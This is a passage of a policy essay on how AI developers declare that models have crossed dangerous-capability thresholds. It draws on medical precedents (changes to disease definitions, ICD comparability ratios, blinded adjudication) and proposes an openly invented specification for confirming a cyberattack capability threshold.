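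The November declaration could also turn out to be early. If the expected acceleration never arrives, Anthropic will have announced a crossing that didn't happen in any ordinary sense. The declaration would still be right under Anthropic's own definition, which requires only an honest expectation, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong. METR's October estimate suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating, but the company has kept the forecasts behind its decision secret. Without even a rough figure and a date, nobody outside the company will be able to check in a year whether its expectation was accurate.

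## Procedures that protect a definition from both errors

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold four times in less than two years, and every version still required someone to judge whether the company had crossed it. Better wording can narrow that judgment but probably can't remove it. But a developer can settle in advance who makes the judgment, by when, on what evidence, and what happens to older results if the definition changes. Medicine has tried several such procedures, and researchers have checked how well some of them work.

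### A checklist for changing a definition

Until 2017, medical panels had no guidelines for deciding whether to change the definition of a disease. *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) proposed a checklist. A group of 13 people found 12 issues in the medical literature and reduced them to eight items through rounds of feedback and a one-day meeting. The right-hand column below adapts each item to AI and is not part of the original checklist.

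| Item | What a medical panel should establish | Possible equivalent for an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | How the old and new definitions differ | Both wordings, plus any change to tests, elicitation or cutoff |
| Number affected | How many more or fewer people would have the disease | Which existing models would change status |
| Trigger | Why the panel is considering a change | Why now, and which test results staff had already seen |
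| Prognosis | How well each definition predicts outcomes that matter | How well each predicts success at a harmless stand-in for the attack |
| Precision | Whether doctors agree on who has the disease | Whether two teams give the same model the same status |
| Benefit | What patients gain from the new definition | Harm prevented by guarding the models it adds |
| Harm | What patients lose | Honest work that the safeguards would block |
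| Net effect | The balance of benefit and harm | The same balance, with the estimates behind it |

*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) applied the checklist to a decision that a panel had already made. In 2013, DSM-5 widened the definition of ADHD. Symptoms had to appear before age 12 instead of age 7, and they no longer had to cause impairment by that age. The panel expected the changes to have a negligible effect on the number of diagnoses. It relied on a study of 2,322 British twins, in which 66 children had ADHD with symptoms before age 7 and only two more qualified under the later age limit.

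That study tested the change in age but not the removal of the impairment requirement, and Sanders and colleagues found no study that tested both. They also found nothing on how the additional patients would fare or whether clinicians would apply the new criterion consistently. The panel's main document explaining the change was no longer publicly available.

So the checklist can expose gaps in a panel's evidence, but nobody has shown that panels make better decisions when they use it. Sanders and colleagues applied it years after the decision, and two of the four had helped write it. Doust and colleagues asked guideline groups to pilot and validate the checklist, which would be a better test. Using it would at least take little work for an AI developer, since a new definition usually affects only a handful of models.

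### Letting people keep a diagnosis

DSM-5 also merged several autism diagnoses into one, autism spectrum disorder, and changed the behavior required for a diagnosis. Some people would have lost their diagnosis, and possibly the services that came with it. The manual therefore lets people with an established diagnosis under the previous edition keep an autism diagnosis, even if they do not meet the new criteria.

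Estimates of how many people need this protection vary. *A Further Examination of the DSM-5 Autism Spectrum Disorder Criteria in Practice* (Taheri, Perry and Factor, 2014) cites an earlier finding that only 62% of children with one of two older diagnoses met the new criteria. The CDC found a smaller loss when it applied both definitions to the records of children who were 8 in 2014. The number with autism fell by 18% under the new criteria alone, but by only 4% when the transition rule let existing diagnoses count, according to Disability Scoop's *Evolving Definition Of Autism Prompts Questions About Prevalence*.

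The two definitions are less interchangeable than the 4% figure suggests. The CDC's report, *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, notes that its method can separate children who showed the required behavior from those who qualified only through an earlier diagnosis. The CDC also had two reviewers independently score a random 10% of the records, and they agreed on 89.1% of the children under the old definition and 92.3% under the new one. The ADHD panel had no such evidence about its own change.

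*The DSM-5 introduction of the Social (Pragmatic) Communication Disorder*, a philosophical review, calls the transition rule a "grandfather clause" and objects that it creates contradictions between the old and new systems. Suppose two children have the same difficulties with social communication, and neither has ever shown repetitive behavior. The one diagnosed with autism in 2012 can keep that diagnosis, while the one first assessed in 2014 may be diagnosed with social communication disorder instead. This inconsistency is reasonable to accept in order to keep people's services in place, but it is awkward for anyone studying autism.

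An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a model that has crossed a threshold keeps that status when the definition changes. This would stop the developer from undoing a crossing by rewriting the definition. But the rule can't correct a crossing that the developer declared too early, and may prolong the error.

### Coding the same deaths twice

American statisticians classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). When they moved from its ninth to its tenth revision in 1999, the number of deaths from some causes changed abruptly. To measure the break, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took about 1.85 million deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, and compared their codes under both revisions. They calculated a comparability ratio for each cause:

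C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision / deaths assigned to it under the old one

CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease. The number of deaths attributed to pneumonia fell mostly because of one coding rule. When a certificate lists pneumonia together with a disease that could have led to it, coders using the tenth revision are more likely to name the other disease as the underlying cause. Someone who didn't know this could have thought pneumonia had suddenly become much less deadly.

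Analysts can correct for the break by multiplying the old count by the comparability ratio. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives septicemia, a severe blood infection, as an example, with a ratio of 1.19. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicemia deaths in 1998, equivalent to about 377 under ICD-10. If the state had recorded 377 in 1999, the apparent rise of 60 deaths would have come entirely from the change in coding.

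Many cases can change category even when the ratio is close to 1. For cancer the ratio was about 1.01, although many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out of it, mostly to HIV and to tumors of uncertain behavior. This matters even more with small numbers. Suppose three of a developer's ten models cross a threshold under the old definition and three under the new one. The ratio is exactly 1, but they may not be the same three models. A developer should therefore publish each model's result under both definitions as well as the totals.

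Changing a classification is slow and expensive. Anderson (2023) recalls in *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* that the United States took seven years to put ICD-10 into use, largely because of the work on its coding software. Health agencies still think dual coding is worth the effort. The United States plans another comparability study for ICD-11, and the Pan American Health Organization's guidance, *Transition to ICD-11*, includes dual coding to keep the new data comparable with the old.

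The first results suggest the effort is worthwhile. *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10* (Harb, Sinno and colleagues, 2026) found that the ratio of noncommunicable to communicable disease in Lebanon was 3.4 under the tenth revision and 2.3 under the eleventh.

### Blinded outcome committees

In many medical trials, someone has to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient has improved. Assessors who know which patients received the new treatment may see what they hope to see, so researchers often use blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment each patient received.

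*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average. In a typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. A few doubtful cases all judged in the same direction can therefore change a result considerably, even if the assessors agree about most patients.

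Large trials often send such cases to a central committee of experts. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients, found that these committees did not change the estimated treatment effect on average. This is weaker evidence against using committees than it seems, because the local assessors in 35 of the trials were also blinded, which left little bias to correct.

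In the other 12 trials, the method of choosing cases seemed to matter. In only two of them, committees looked for events independently, and the local assessors' results favored the new treatment more than the committees' did. In the other ten, committees judged only events that unblinded local staff had identified, and the difference went slightly the other way. Each result could be due to chance, but the variation between the groups of trials was statistically significant. One plausible explanation is that committees can't correct for events they aren't shown.

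A committee that reviewed only the crossings a developer had declared could overturn a premature declaration but would never find a missed crossing. The committee also needs to see the tests that models failed, preferably without knowing which model produced each result. This blinding can fail, as it did in some surgical trials where X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. A model's writing style could reveal which model it was just as easily. Blinding is probably most useful when a person has to decide why a model failed, and less useful when a computer log records whether it broke into a system.

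### An invented specification

The following specification, including its numbers, is an invented example. No developer or regulator uses it, and nobody has tested it. It applies the medical procedures to one threshold, the ability to break into hardened computer systems without human help.

The indicator is a test on 100 private systems, which testers draw from a larger pool under a written rule. The model gets five attempts at each system, with $2,000 of computing power per attempt, and passes if it succeeds at least once. A full test costs up to $1 million in computing power. Reviewers who don't know which model was tested read the failed attempts and order a retry if the setup caused the failure.

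**Alert.** A model that passes 20 systems reaches the alert threshold, and the developer has 30 days to test it again with stronger elicitation. Pistillo would rather have standards bodies draw up a shared list of precursor skills, which here might include finding an unknown flaw without being able to exploit it. If developers agreed on such a list, it could replace the lower score.

**Provisional status.** The main cutoff is 50 systems, but by the Wilson interval, a model that passes as few as 41 could plausibly have a true pass rate of 50%. Such a model therefore gets provisional status and full safeguards on the same day. The developer then has 90 days to reach a finding. If the evidence is still unclear, the developer can renew the status for another 90 days, but must publish a rough probability that the model has the ability, what evidence is missing and who is collecting it. The safeguards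 stay in place in the meantime.

**Confirmation.** During those 90 days, an outside team tests the model on 100 new systems, using its own elicitation methods. The model has crossed the threshold if it passed at least 100 of the 200 systems across both tests, and has not crossed it if it passed 86 or fewer. A total from 87 to 99 leaves its status provisional.

Adding the two scores works better than requiring two passes in a row, which makes missed crossings more likely. If luck in the choice of systems is the only source of error, a model with a true pass rate of 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching the main cutoff on one test, but only about a 9% chance on the two combined. A model with a true pass rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of falling short on one test and about a 7% chance on the two combined. Luck alone would make the two scores differ by more than 15 points only about 3%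 of the time. If they do, the higher score counts for both tests until the teams have explained the gap, because a success is better evidence than a failure.

One named person decides whether a model has reached the threshold. That person reports to the board, does not work on the product, and has no pay or shares that depend on its sales. The chief executive can overrule the decision only in a public statement.

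**Revisions.** A new definition applies only to models whose first test starts after its publication. Older models keep their status, and the developer can withdraw a finding that a model crossed the threshold only with new evidence under the definition used to make that finding. Changes to the tasks, elicitation, cutoff or baseline count as revisions. Baseline changes are included because they can let risk rise gradually, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". For 24 months after a revision, the developer reports every model's result under both definitions and answers the eight adapted checklist items.

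| Rule | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 20 passes | Late recognition | Extra tests on models that turn out to be harmless |
| Provisional status from 41 passes, with a 90-day deadline | Missed crossings, and precautions that continue without review | Safeguards on some harmless models |
| Second test by an outside team | Premature misclassification, and misses caused by weak elicitation | Up to another $1 million, and outside access to the model |
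| Named decider outside the product line | Both errors, when sales or publicity favor one finding | Slower decisions by someone who may know the model less well |
| Revisions for later models only | Retrospective misclassification | Outdated labels on older models |
| Both definitions for 24 months | Retrospective misclassification that totals would hide | Duplicate tests and more complicated reports |

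The specification only determines whether a model has the ability. Deciding whether safeguards make the model safe enough to release is a separate step, as the Frontier Model Forum also notes.

### The specification applied to past cases

Rules that fit cases with known outcomes are easy to design, so a good fit here proves little. The cutoffs don't apply to other tests, but the procedures mostly do.

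OpenAI resolved Astra's provisional status in 25 days, well within the limit. But the strongest evidence came from its own specialists, while the outside lab Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Under the specification, Astra would probably still have been provisional on 1 September, and would have stayed so until an outside team had tried it on more hardened systems. The safeguards and the release two days later could have been the same, and if OpenAI's finding was right, the specification would only have delayed that finding.

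Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without setting a date for a decision. The specification would have required a finding or a public explanation by the end of August, and again in November and February. It still would not have produced an answer, because the laboratory trial took too long and its results were ambiguous. It also would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing the ASL-3 security standard in May, because the specification's rules on revisions don't cover safeguards.

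The specification would have made the most difference for the AI research threshold. Anthropic's private estimate, just below a doubling, would have led to provisional status when the company published its Risk Report on 14 August. The 90 days would have run out on 12 November, two days after Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The finding might have come at about the same time, but the public would have known about the doubt three months earlier. Anthropic would also have had to assess Mythos 5.2 under the 2024 wording, which might have shown a crossing. Other parts of the specification don't fit this threshold. A rule about later models is hard to apply to a whole company's pace, and no outside team can test that pace again, so METR could only reanalyze Anthropic's data.

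### Objections and replies

A developer can formally follow rules like these and still get the answer it wants. The ADHD panel reviewed the literature and invited public comments, yet it changed a criterion with almost no relevant evidence. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* points out that the boundary of a disease can move through a new formal definition, new tests, or a shift in the implicit threshold. The last is the hardest to notice. For example, AI reviewers could gradually change how they judge failed attempts without anyone deciding they should.

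One remedy is to keep 50 records of failed tests and mix them in with the new records each year. If reviewers first blamed the setup for ten of the 50 failures but blame it for only four a year later, their standard has changed, and new models will tend to score lower than they would have before. This works like double coding. It can't detect half-hearted elicitation, so the outside team does its own, and no written rule helps much if the developer picks a team that wants to please it. The objection is therefore partly right. But even a developer that follows the procedure only for show has to publish dated scores and reasons, and outsiders can use these as evidence against it, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework.

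Some questions, especially in biology, take much longer than 90 days to answer. Renewals are allowed because a strict deadline would push the developer to guess, and a guess could produce either error. A developer could renew a provisional rating indefinitely, but it would at least have to admit every three months that it still didn't know the answer, and admit it if nobody was collecting the missing evidence. Keeping the safeguards on after the deadline matters a great deal, because otherwise a developer could get rid of them by working slowly.

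The rule on revisions has a different weakness, because the old definition may have been wrong. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its original self-replication threshold did not justify ASL-3 protections. If a model had already crossed that threshold, the specification would have kept the crossing on record even after the company had good reason to abandon the threshold. But the developer could keep the record while relaxing the safeguards and publishing its reasons, just as the label for osteoporosis in Austria can stay while the treatment changes. An outdated label also does less harm to a model than to a person, because developers replace most models within a year or two.

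An old definition can also be too lax, so that a dangerous model keeps its clearance. The developer should then add safeguards to the model immediately, which the specification does not prevent.
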